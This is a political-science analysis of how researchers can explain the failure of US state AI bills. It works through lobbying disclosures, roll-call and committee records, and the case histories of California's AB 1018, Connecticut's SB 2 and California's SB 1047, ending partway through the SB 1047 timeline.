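In California, lobbying firms and their clients file quarterly reports with the Secretary of State. The *Lobbying Manual* (2019), a guide from the state's Fair Political Practices Commission, tells them to list only bills they "actively lobbied", not those they only monitored. A bill counts as actively lobbied if someone contacted an official directly, or had instructions to, in order to influence it. Lobbyists itemize even small gifts, such as a $9.50 get-well basket for a senator's daughter in one sample form, but the forms don't show whether the client wanted a bill to pass.

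A 2022 California law, SB 459, will require filers to state their position on each bill and identify the bills on which they ran issue advertisements, according to the FPPC. Plural Policy's *SB 459* explains that the requirement starts one year after the Secretary of State certifies a new online filing system. In May 2026 the CAL-ACCESS Replacement System project (2026) expected to open that system in mid-November, so on its schedule the requirement would begin in late 2027. For the California AI bills of 2024 to 2026, researchers have to use letters, testimony and committee analyses to find out who supported or opposed each bill.

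Some states already collect information on whether lobbyists support or oppose bills. Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) gives examples from Colorado, Nebraska, Wisconsin and Montana, and notes that a New York bill, S9557, would require the same disclosure there. Colorado's system is one of the most detailed. A lobbyist's client reports whether it is supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring each bill, which is one reason the dispute over Colorado's AI Act is easier to study than most.

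Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024), in *CHORUS*, gathered about 13 million positions on bills in 17 states. Only eight of those states had lobbying records that showed positions, so the researchers took the rest of the positions from testimony and witness lists. Even lobbying records that show positions often don't reveal which side a group is on. In Colorado, 57.5 percent of the lobbying entries were neutral, compared with about 26 percent in both Nebraska and Wisconsin. A group listed as neutral might be watching the bill, negotiating over its wording, or keeping its position private. Neutral positions were much less common in Colorado's public testimony, where they made up 7.3 percent of the records.

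Researchers studying Congress have to look outside the official filings for groups' positions on bills. Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020), in *Large-N bill positions data from MapLight.org*, describe about 130,000 positions that the nonprofit MapLight collected on bills from 2005 to 2018, and caution that MapLight's research process affected which positions it recorded. These data are especially useful for studying stalled bills because groups often take a position when a bill is introduced, long before any vote. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz combined group positions, cosponsorships and votes on 1,007 bills to compare those that died in committee with those that advanced, and found that moderate proposals advanced more readily than partisan ones. So a bill that drew heavy opposition from one side may also have been a partisan bill, which was less likely to advance.

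### Building a table for one bill

A researcher can organize the lobbying on a bill in a table with one row per client and reporting period. The FPPC's sample form for a lobbying firm, which uses invented clients, can illustrate this with AB 268 as the example bill.

| Client | Side | When | Bills listed | Fee | Share spent on AB 268 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Care Providers' Association | Not recorded | January–March | AB 12, AB 58, AB 268 | $9,000 | Somewhere up to $9,000 |
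| Evercare, Inc. | Not recorded | January–March | AB 268, SB 243 | $10,000 | Somewhere up to $10,000 |

The two clients may have spent anywhere from almost nothing to almost $19,000 on AB 268. Dividing each fee equally among the bills it covered gives $8,000 ($3,000 + $5,000), but that is only a guess, since clients rarely care about all their bills equally. When someone claims that a company "spent $2 million to kill" a bill, the figure is usually the company's total for the quarter or the year, including its lobbying on everything else.

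The researcher then records each group's position from letters, hearing records and staff analyses, noting the date and the version of the bill. A group may oppose a bill in April and go neutral in June, and if the bill was amended in between, that change is probably the most informative entry in the table. Letters are also better for timing, because a filing for July to September can't show whether a client lobbied the legislature before the final vote or the governor after it.

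Bill numbers also cause mistakes. The California Target Book, a guide to the state's politics, warns that lobbying filings give a bill's number without its session. California reuses numbers, so a search for AB 1035 can return filings about an older AB 1035. Company names are inconsistent too. Hall and colleagues found 4,371 names in the Massachusetts records, belonging to about 2,670 separate entities.

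The industry explanation fails a hoop test if the finished table shows no company or association that lobbied on the bill, wrote a letter or testified. Even if several did, the table can't show whether they affected the outcome.

### Opponents and the agenda

*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) compares many bills using lobbying position records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. These records cover every bill on which groups reported lobbying, including the many that did not advance. Lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, and lobbying against a bill predicted it better than lobbying in favor.

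Butler and Miller then tested whether lobbyists win by changing legislators' minds. Members of the committee handling a bill did not vote differently when more groups lobbied on one side, but lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda at all. This suggests that lobbyists work mainly through agenda control, so an analyst who looks for industry influence in roll calls may miss most of it.

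The study doesn't establish that lobbying caused the outcomes. Opponents might lobby against bills that committee chairs already dislike, so lobbying could predict failure without causing it. The study could also understate lobbying's effect, since lobbyists tend to focus on bills that might pass.

An experiment avoids both problems because the researcher decides at random who gets lobbied. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four such experiments, run with real lobbyists in two state legislatures. In each, a lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators information about a pending bill or budget item, and the researchers recorded whether they publicly supported it.

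| Experiment | Lobbyist and method | Measure of support | Not lobbied | Lobbied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | Veterans' advocate, meetings in person | Cosponsoring the bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Northeastern state, 2016 | A college's lobbyist, email | Tweeting support | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Same state, 2017 | Same lobbyist, email and post | Tweeting support | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Same state, 2018 | President of a colleges' association, email | Tweeting support | 0% | 0% |

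None of the differences is statistically significant. In the first experiment, lobbying lowered support by an estimated 1.2 percentage points (standard error 2.1) after adjusting for which bills the lobbyist covered. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 5 points to a rise of about 3, so they rule out a large gain but not a small one.

In the southern experiment, a nonpartisan legislative staffer also briefed other legislators with the same information, and 26.7 percent of them supported the bills. The researchers conclude that legislators trust a staffer more than an advocate. That is plausible, but the staffer happened to get some of the more popular bills. After adjustment, the gain was 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, so it could be due to chance.

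Butler and Miller's results are fairly consistent with these experiments. The lobbyists in the experiments asked ordinary legislators for support, mostly late in the process. In the northeastern experiments, the researchers excluded party leaders, who held key posts or whom the lobbyists insisted on contacting themselves. Party leaders decide which bills come up, and Butler and Miller found an association between lobbying and those decisions. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbying may work better on gatekeepers, or earlier, while members are still drafting a bill.

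The best-known study of lobbying in Congress is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four coauthors. They followed a random sample of 98 lobbied issues for four years and interviewed more than 300 people involved. Policy did not change at all on most of the issues, and the side with more money was not much more likely to win.

Money may still matter in politics. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side of an issue, which evened out resources between the sides. Existing law also reflected earlier contests, so groups that had won in the past needed only to prevent change. AI differs in that few laws dealt with it until recently, so companies that want to keep the status quo are defending an absence of rules.

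### Why spending is a poor measure of influence

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006) explained this by treating lobbying as a subsidy. A legislator who wants to fight an AI bill has few staff and many other concerns, and a trade association can supply research, amendments, arguments and a list of allies. The lobbyist changes how much the legislator does without changing what the legislator believes. Lerner describes another theory, in which groups lobby their friends to stop opponents from winning them over. Under either theory, a record of many meetings between a company and a bill's leading critic is weak evidence that the company caused the critic's opposition.

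Groups also spend more when they face a greater threat. *Endogenous Cost Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Cameron, 2019) studied more than 50,000 annual spending records from 12 states and total spending in 38 states. Groups spent more when the legislature was further from them ideologically. Total spending rose about 23 percent in years when states wrote their budgets, since a budget threatens nearly every group that benefits from existing policy.

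Lobbying can appear to help bills pass when it actually hurts their chances, if companies lobby most on the bills that are most likely to pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies ignore 80 AI bills that each have a 5 percent chance of passing. They spend heavily against 20 others, cutting each bill's chance from 60 to 40 percent. About 4 of the ignored bills and 8 of the lobbied ones would pass. The heavily lobbied bills would be eight times as likely to become law (40 ÷ 5), even though lobbying stopped about four of them.

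Companies can influence legislation without spending anything on lobbying. A sponsor who expects a well-funded fight may never introduce a strong bill, or may weaken it in advance, leaving the companies nothing to lobby against. Lobbying spending is also small compared with what is at stake. Lerner notes that the whole US car industry spent $70 million on federal lobbying in 2019, when the market for new vehicles was worth almost half a trillion dollars.

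To get around these problems, a study has to estimate what would have happened to the bill without the lobbying. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode did this for the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions but died in the Senate after passing the House in 2009. They used movements in share prices and in a betting market on climate legislation to estimate how much each listed company stood to gain or lose from the bill, then related these estimates to the companies' lobbying spending. In a 2019 paper, they concluded that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. They also found that companies expecting to lose lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain.

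This is unusually strong evidence about a single bill, but it doesn't settle whether lobbying caused the failure. Lobbying raised the estimated chance of failure from 45 to 58 percent, a risk ratio of about 1.3. By Dawid and Musio's formula, the probability that lobbying caused the failure is at least 22 percent (13 ÷ 58). If the lobbying could only have hurt the bill, the probability equals that minimum, and the bill would probably have failed anyway. The estimate also depends on a model linking spending to the bill's chances, and few AI bills have a betting market or a clear effect on share prices that could be used to build such a model.

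### Getting what you asked for

Another approach, called preference attainment, measures how close the final policy came to what each group wanted, without examining the lobbying itself. For a bill with several disputed provisions, a researcher might score each provision separately and average the scores. The method needs only positions and outcomes, and it captures influence through any channel, including private calls and unspoken threats.

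The flaw in preference attainment is that a group can get what it wanted without having had any effect. The method would count the removal of two words from A3411 as a win for CCIA, which had objected to them, even if the sponsors' own lawyers had suggested the cuts. It also can't detect the influence of a group that loses but makes the outcome much less bad for itself, unless the researcher knows what the bill would have looked like without that group's lobbying.

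Because most bills fail, success rates make opponents look more influential than supporters. At the 2025 pass rate of 12 percent, an organization that opposed 100 state AI bills at random and then did nothing would have got its way on about 88, while one that supported 100 at random would have succeeded on about 12. The opponent would look about seven times as powerful. A fairer score would compare each group's success with how often similar bills pass or fail. It would also help to compare groups that lobbied with groups that wanted the same result but didn't lobby for it.

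Disagreement over method explains part of a well-known dispute about who has influence in Washington. Hall and colleagues contrast Baumgartner's finding of little connection between resources and success with a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who concluded that business interests have more influence than mass-membership groups. Gilens and Page compared the preferences of citizens and major interest groups with the outcomes of 1,779 policy proposals. This is a form of preference attainment with statistical controls, but the controls can't fully separate influence from agreement. Baumgartner's team instead asked whether the better-funded side of an issue tends to win, so both findings could be correct.

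### AI companies' spending

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million of federal lobbying for 2025, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 respectively in 2024. Meta spent over $26 million in 2025, but its lobbyists also worked on privacy, child safety and competition law. Neither the federal forms nor California's quarterly reports separate what a company spent lobbying on AI from what it spent on other issues.

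Adding these totals together also doesn't measure opposition to AI regulation, because companies take different positions on it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the AI safety bill that California enacted in 2025, while other companies resisted state rules. Growth in a company's spending is better evidence that it expects lawmakers to act than that it is winning, as de Figueiredo and Cameron's results suggest.

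### What the filings miss

The largest recent sums have gone into elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on campaigns if it does not coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future for the 2026 elections, with more than $100 million in commitments. That is over thirty times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

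Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, so none of this money appears in lobbying records or is linked to a bill number. It could still affect bills in many states if legislators who watched the campaign against Bores decided not to sponsor something similar. A researcher could test this by checking whether legislators, especially those planning to run for Congress, introduced fewer or weaker AI safety bills after August 2025. The comparison would be difficult because federal pressure on state AI laws increased at about the same time.

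Trade associations make it hard to tell which company is behind a position. Under the federal rules, an association must name a member as an affiliate only if the member contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter and actively helps direct the lobbying. Even then, the association can usually point to a membership list on its website instead. A company can therefore say nothing about a popular bill while its association asks for a veto. But members sometimes disagree with their association, so researchers can't safely attribute its letters to every member.

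Companies can also threaten to leave a state. During the debate over California's SB 1047, OpenAI warned in a public letter that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs elsewhere. If a lobbyist makes such a threat in a meeting, the company reports that it lobbied on the bill, but not what the lobbyist said. If an executive makes it in an interview, the company has nothing to report. The possibility of companies leaving can also influence legislators without any threat, because they know where the companies' employees and tax payments are.

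Companies can influence how legislators understand AI before there is a bill to lobby on. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, most of whom represented the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of what AI is and where it is heading made some kinds of regulation seem natural and others infeasible or even un-American. Federal law does not count testimony to a committee as a lobbying contact, so companies would not have to disclose this kind of influence.

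The transcripts show who got to speak and how they framed the issue, but not what the senators would have thought without that testimony. Witnesses with industry backgrounds also don't always take the industry's side, and the last of the six hearings featured former insiders who criticized AI companies. A stronger test would be to look for phrases or definitions that first appeared in a company's testimony and later in a senator's bill. As with Hochul's veto message, though, a match could just reflect a shared vocabulary.

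## What can votes and committee histories reveal about a bill that never passed?

Lobbying records help identify the groups that wanted a bill stopped, while legislative records help identify the officials who could have stopped it and when. Most failed bills never received a floor vote, so their legislative records are mainly lists of terse procedural entries. People misread these entries often enough that news sites and bill trackers have published contradictory accounts of what happened to one prominent California bill.

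### Why floor votes mislead

Roll calls are public, dated and easy to compare, so researchers can use them to estimate how party or ideology affects support for a kind of bill. But they cover only the bills that leaders chose to bring to a vote.

Suppose a 100-member chamber has 20 AI bills, each of which would get 60 votes if nobody lobbied. Companies lobby against ten of them, which cuts support for each to 45 votes. The leaders count votes in advance and call only the other ten bills, which all pass 60 to 40. A researcher who had only the roll calls would see ten comfortable wins and no sign that lobbying had stopped the other ten bills. Butler and Miller's finding that lobbying predicted the agenda but not committee votes fits this pattern.

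### How state legislators voted on AI

For *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) collected 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. They found 32 final-passage roll calls, with more than 1,700 individual votes. Even if each roll call were on a different bill, 149 bills (82 percent) would have no floor vote in the data.

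Their first analysis therefore examines states instead of votes. It estimates each state's chance of adopting its first AI law in each year from 2017, and a second version lets states adopt more than one. Adoption was less likely when unemployment or inflation was higher. It was more likely in states with large economies and where Democrats controlled the whole government, though the evidence for these two patterns was weaker. The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and adoption by neighboring states made no detectable difference.

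The researchers suggest that lawmakers avoid AI policy in hard times because voters associate AI with lost jobs. But unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short, so competing priorities could also explain the unemployment result. The inflation result is weaker than it looks because the study used the national rate, which is the same for all fifty states in any given year, and the data cover only about six years.

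The second analysis compares individual votes on bills that protect people from misuse of AI with votes on other bills, which mostly promote economic development. On the consumer protection bills, Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes, and conservatives were also less supportive. Neither party nor ideology clearly predicted votes on the other bills.

That gap was between a 99.8 percent chance of a yes vote for Democrats and an 84 percent chance for Republicans. Even Republicans usually voted yes, and Parinandi and colleagues note that bills reaching a final vote usually pass. The data can't show how Republicans would have voted on the consumer protection bills that leaders never brought to a vote.

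The paper also reports that party unity has grown faster on AI votes than on other votes. Its measure compares the size of the majority within each party but ignores which side that majority took. A unanimous vote therefore gets the same score as one that splits exactly along party lines, so a rising score doesn't necessarily mean more conflict.

The data end in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators have since taken up subjects that hardly appear in the study. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list 2026 laws in Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and California on outside assessment of AI systems, an idea they say has bipartisan support. But the partisan split over consumer protection remains. When California's Assembly passed a bill on automated decisions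 in June 2025, only Democrats voted for it.

### Deciding what gets a vote

In their 2005 book *Setting the Agenda*, Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins described the majority party in the US House as a cartel whose leaders keep a bill off the floor if most of the party's members oppose it. They called this power negative agenda control. A party is "rolled" when a bill passes even though most of its members oppose it, and Cox and McCubbins found that this rarely happened to the majority party but often happened to the minority.

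Many bills die without anyone blocking them, because committees give other bills priority. The political scientist Glen Krutz used "winnowing" to describe how congressional committees pick a few hundred bills to consider out of several thousand. Committees can't study everything, so they rely on cues such as the sponsor's position and effort.

Power can also operate before anyone writes a bill. In the early 1960s, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that political scientists who studied only decisions were missing the power to keep an issue from coming up for decision, and they called the result a "nondecision". For example, when sponsors weaken a bill in advance to avoid a fight, the provisions they drop have no legislative history.

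A bill that a hostile chair blocked can leave the same committee history as one that nobody had time for. The chair's treatment of other bills can help distinguish the two. Lack of time is a poor explanation if the committee heard twenty less important bills after this one arrived, and hostility is a poor explanation if the committee had already approved AI bills with the same opponents. Nondecisions, in which an issue is kept off the agenda, are harder to find, and a researcher would need interviews, early drafts or comparisons with similar bills elsewhere.

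### Reading a bill's history

California's AB 1018 shows how much a fuller history can establish. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill would have required businesses and public agencies to tell people when an automated system helped make an important decision about them, such as one about a job, a lease or medical care, and to let them appeal. The 2025 version would also have required developers to test their systems for bias. The entries below come from FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*, a copy of the legislature's action list.

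| Date | Entry | What it tells a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| March 28, 2025 | Hearing canceled at the author's request | Opponents did not formally cause the first delay |
| April 22 | Assembly privacy committee approves, 9–3 | Little, because Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee |
| May 14 and 23 | Sent to the Assembly suspense file, then released, 10–3 | Its cost did not stop it |
| June 2 | Assembly passes it, 50–16 | It had nine more votes than it needed |
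| June 26 and July 15 | Senate committee postpones the hearing, then approves, 11–2 | The postponement did not kill it |
| August 18 and 29 | Sent to the Senate suspense file, then released, 5–2 | Its cost did not stop it here either |
| September 13 | Moved to the inactive file at Senator Wiener's request | It stopped before a Senate floor vote |
| August 21, 2026 | Returned from the inactive file and amended | The author was still trying to pass it |
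| August 28 and 30 | Amended again, then ordered to third reading | It was in line for a final vote |

An entry shows who formally took a step, but someone else may have decided on it. The September 2025 entry names Scott Wiener, the senator best known for writing AI safety bills, probably because an Assembly bill needs a senator to present it on the Senate floor and he was filling that role. The bill's author had announced the pause herself the day before. Someone who read only the entry might conclude that Wiener had killed the bill.

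Amendments are often more informative than votes. A spring 2025 committee analysis, reproduced on CalMatters' *AB 1018* page, describes what a coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted. By August 2026 the sponsors had conceded much of it.

| The coalition's request in 2025 | The bill in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Replace outside audits with self-assessments | No audits, and no required assessments either |
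| Delete the right to opt out of automated decisions | Deleted |
| Delete the notices and the right to appeal | Kept, but mostly for decisions that harm the person |
| Let only the attorney general enforce the law | Other public bodies could still sue |

In *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), the Orange County Business Council acknowledged that the amendments had substantially narrowed the bill but still opposed it. Its remaining objections were to any new state framework of compliance duties and liability. This counts against the idea that better drafting alone would have won business support, but it doesn't show that business opposition stopped the bill.

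### The suspense file

The suspense file, where California's fiscal committees put costly bills, is the hardest stage to interpret. LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI manipulated prices* calls the process secretive and reports that one round decided whether more than 30 technology and AI bills would advance.

A California bill can die in committee without receiving a single no vote. SB 1248, a 2026 bill on state agencies' use of automated decision systems, passed its first two Senate committees 13–0 and 9–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248*. The Appropriations Committee then voted 7–0 to place it on the suspense file, and ten days later it held the bill. LegiScan labels the 7–0 vote "PASS" because the motion to put the bill on the file succeeded. An automated count would therefore give 29 votes in favor and none against, even though the bill went no further. Colorado requires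 committees to vote on their bills, so there is a roll call when one fails.

Legislators may hold a bill because of its estimated cost, or use the estimate as an excuse. According to CalMatters (2025), the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, estimated that AB 1018 could cost the state up to $300 million a year. Legislative staff put the cost to state and local bodies in the hundreds of millions. But the state's technology department had reported that no state agency used high-risk automated systems, which would imply a much lower cost for those agencies. The council also opposed the bill, and its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) urged senators to reject it unless its author amended it.

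A researcher can compare a bill's cost estimate with the committee's decisions on similar bills. If the committee released more expensive ones the same day, cost probably wasn't the reason it held this one. Both committees released AB 1018, so any fiscal objection must have affected the bill later, through the governor or on the Senate floor.

### Members who don't vote

In the 50–16 vote on AB 1018, 13 members did not vote. A California bill needs a majority of all seats in the chamber, 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. It also spares a member from publicly opposing a bill that their party or its union allies support.

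AB 1018 received yes votes from 76 percent of the members who voted (50 of 66) but only 63 percent of sitting members (50 of 79). Democrats held 60 seats, so ten Democrats did not vote yes. A study that dropped nonvoters would miss much of this reluctance within the majority party.

Members who don't vote on a bill aren't always opposed to it, since they may be ill or out of the room. A researcher can check whether the member voted on the bills just before and after, and how they voted on the same bill later. Plural Policy's *Vote on AB 1018* records that Lori Wilson, a Democrat, was one of three members who did not vote yes or no in the April privacy committee. In June she voted for the bill on the floor.

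### What happened to AB 1018

Accounts of the bill's fate disagree. StateScoop's *California’s high-risk AI bill fails to advance* (2025) reported that it had stalled in the state assembly, although the Assembly had passed it three months earlier. PRIA's *Automated decision systems* labels it "Passed", perhaps because it had passed one chamber. In September 2026, after the session ended, GovBuddy's *AB 1018* still listed it as pending in the second chamber. Its summary also described impact assessments that the latest bill text, on the same page, no longer required.

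The action list shows that the bill stopped on the Senate floor without a vote in 2025, but it stayed alive because that was the first year of a two-year session. In 2026, its last recorded action was the August 30 order to third reading, which was still the latest entry on LegiScan's *Legislative Research* page on September 12. The legislature had to pass ordinary bills by August 31, so California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* is correct to list the bill as dead. Other trackers may be slow to show this because the official history can be slow. An unrelated bill with the same number, AB 1018 from 2015, got its closing entry on November 30, 2016, three months after that session's deadline.

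The reason AB 1018 stalled is harder to establish than the outcome. *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), published by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office in September, said the pause would allow more work with stakeholders and talks with Governor Newsom's office. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that industry concerns "helped scuttle" the bill. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which co-sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that she had never seen so many lobbyists working against an AI bill in the Senate. She also thought the bill could have passed and that supporters had paused it to work with the governor.

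Gordon had a motive to say so, but the numbers make it plausible. No Democrat voted against the bill in either Senate committee. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, and if five in six had supported the bill, as Assembly Democrats did, it would have had 25 votes, four more than it needed. However, committee votes can overstate support because members sometimes let a colleague's bill advance while they wait for amendments.

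About a month after AB 1018 was paused, Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated automated decisions at work. He called its notice requirements "unfocused" and pointed to new privacy regulations that might address the problem, according to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The veto came too late to have caused the pause, but it suggests that there was good reason to expect a veto of AB 1018 too. The pause could reflect both industry lobbying and an expected veto, because companies could have lobbied the governor.

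An expected veto explains AB 1018's failure in 2026 less well. Newsom signed a narrower workplace bill, SB 947, which Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, counts among the year's wins. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills on the unions' list and vetoed the other two. AB 1018 never reached his desk, so it can't have been on that list, even though a large union had cosponsored it. The bill's supporters may have had other priorities.

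The bill may also have failed for lack of time. California requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a vote, so the August 28 amendments left almost no time before the deadline, and the Assembly would still have had to approve the Senate's changes. But the bill had sat in the inactive file until August 21, and the history doesn't show why the author waited. The legislature did pass her AB 1405, which Kalkar and colleagues list among the laws enacted in 2026. It requires AI auditors to register with the state. AB 1018's requirement to hire such auditors was removed that same year.

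### Connecticut's Senate Bill 2

Connecticut's Senate voted on an AI bill in two consecutive years, but the House never did. State senator James Maroney's SB 2 of 2024 would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to guard against discrimination. The Senate passed it 24–12, matching the party split. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, opposed it because he feared it would discourage AI businesses and didn't want the state to move ahead of others. The House, which Democrats also controlled, never called a vote.

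Maroney returned in 2025 with a narrower SB 2, and the Senate passed it 32–4. The chamber had 25 Democrats, so at least seven of its 11 Republicans voted yes. Lamont still objected, and the session again ended without a House vote.

A search for SB 2 would miss HB 5222, an omnibus bill the legislature passed in May 2026. Kalkar and colleagues describe its pilot program, which lets the state choose up to five independent organizations to assess AI systems against state risk standards. The pilot requires far less of companies than the 2024 bill would have.

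### An expected veto or too few votes?

Either Lamont's opposition or weak support in the House could explain why SB 2 never got a vote there. The two explanations overlap because support strong enough to pass a bill may be too weak to override a veto. The Connecticut House has 151 members, so a bill needs 76 votes to pass if everyone is present. Overriding a veto takes 101 votes in the House and 24 of the 36 in the Senate.

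| House members in favor | If the governor would sign | If the governor would veto |
|---|---|---|
| 75 or fewer | Fails | Fails |
| 76 to 100 | Becomes law | Passes, but the veto stands |
| 101 or more | Becomes law | Legislature could override |

The veto threat matters in the middle row. House Democrats had 98 seats in 2024. If the House had split along party lines as the Senate did, SB 2 would have had enough votes to pass but three too few to override a veto. An expected veto is therefore a good explanation for the bill's failure that year, although the leaders' private vote count could disprove it.

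The 2025 vote is more puzzling. If House members had supported the bill at the Senate's rate of 89 percent, it would have had about 134 votes, far more than an override needs. But senators may have been more willing to vote yes if they expected the House to stop the bill, and members who would vote for a bill might not vote to override a governor of their own party. Cox and McCubbins's theory suggests that Democratic leaders would avoid a public fight with their own governor because it could damage the party.

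Statements from House leaders are weaker evidence than they seem, because a speaker who lacks the votes might also cite a veto threat, to blame the governor and spare members an awkward choice. A dated vote count would be much better evidence, as would a record of members asking for changes that the governor hadn't requested. The 2026 law doesn't show whether the House or the governor was the obstacle, because a modest pilot could have satisfied a reluctant House as easily as a reluctant governor.

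A change of governor can help show whether a bill stalled because legislators expected a veto or because it lacked votes. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If Bauer-Kahan reintroduces the August 2026 text of AB 1018 and the Senate passes it soon after a more sympathetic governor takes over, an expected veto will look like a better explanation for the earlier failures. If the bill stalls again on the Senate floor, a shortage of votes will look more likely. The comparison will be imperfect because the November 2026 elections will also have changed some of the senators.

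## Did the reasons given for vetoing California's SB 1047 match the evidence?

An expected veto leaves little evidence, as with AB 1018 and Connecticut's SB 2, but a governor who vetoes a bill usually explains why in writing. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, on September 29, 2024, he objected that it regulated AI models by their size and ignored how people use them. Many of the bill's supporters called this a pretext and blamed technology companies or Newsom's hopes of becoming president. These explanations are easier to test than most because opponents made their arguments in dated letters and Newsom discussed the bill publicly while deciding.

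### What a governor gains from a stated reason

Most research on vetoes concerns presidents. In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), the political scientist Charles Cameron treated a veto as a move in a negotiation. Congress doesn't know exactly what a president will accept, so a president may veto a tolerable bill to seem harder to please and get a better one later.

A governor may veto a bill he prefers to no law in order to get a weaker one later. Suppose laws are scored from 0 (no law) to 10 (the strictest), the governor's ideal is 4, and the legislature passes a 7. The bill is 3 points from his ideal and no law is 4 points away, so he would rather sign than have no law. But if a veto persuades legislators that his ideal is 2.5, they will send him a 5 the next year, the strictest bill a governor with that ideal would sign. Over the two years, the outcomes are a total of 5 points from his ideal if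 he vetoes (4, then 1) and 6 if he signs (3 each year). Cameron found that when Congress returned to a bill after a veto, it usually made concessions.

Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty added voters to the model in a 2001 article, *The Politics of Blame*. Voters are also unsure what a president wants, and a veto of a popular bill suggests that his views are further from theirs than they thought. A hostile Congress may pass a bill to provoke a veto. Presidents' approval ratings did tend to fall after vetoes.

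Neither theory is about the wording of veto messages, but together they suggest what a governor might get out of each kind of reason.

| Reason in the message | What the governor gains | What it can cost later |
|---|---|---|
| A defect in the text | Keeps the sponsor friendly and invites a new bill | He must sign the repaired bill or look insincere |
| The bill is too weak | Looks tougher than the legislature | Legislators may send a stronger bill |
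| Too little evidence | Buys time for a study | The study may support the bill |
| Congress should act | Avoids judging the policy | Undermines the state's other laws |
| Cost | Hard to dispute when money is short | Loses force when revenue recovers |
| Harm to business | Pleases companies | Displeases voters who like the bill |

A governor loses support by telling voters that a popular bill would hurt business, which makes that reason more believable. Calling the bill too weak does a governor almost no political harm on the day of the veto, so an insincere governor would readily say it.

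A veto does not always mean that the governor would sign a revised bill. In one recent year, according to LAist, Newsom vetoed 13.4 percent of the bills that reached him, and he had vetoed six of those rejected bills before.

### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener's bill applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *SB 1047* (June 2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described such models as "not yet known to exist".

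SB 1047 would have required developers of the models it covered to write and follow a safety protocol, report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and be able to shut down any model they controlled. These rules were meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and started planning for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

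The bill became weaker as it advanced. According to KQED's *California Blinks* (2024), Wiener removed a planned state oversight division and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred. Early versions also included perjury penalties, according to Kohler and Klaus's *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. The final text required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply to companies whose products cause harm.

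### From introduction to veto

The votes in this timeline come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the official action list.

| 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill |
| April 2 to May 16 | Three Senate committees approve it, 9–0, 11–0 and 5–0 |
| May 21 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| June 18 and July 2 | Two Assembly committees approve it, 8–0 and 9–1 |
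| August 2 | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz writes to Wiener against it |
| August 7 | Representative Zoe Lofgren, the top Democrat on the US House science committee, writes to Wiener against it |
| August 15 | Eight House Democrats ask Newsom for a veto, and Assembly Appropriations releases the bill with amendments, 11–3 |
| August 19 | Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo urge the Assembly speaker to stop the amended bill |
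| August 28 and 29 | The Assembly passes it, 48–16, and the Senate accepts the changes, 30–9 |
| August 30 | Technology trade associations ask Newsom for a veto |
| September 17 | Newsom says he worries about a "chilling effect" on AI |
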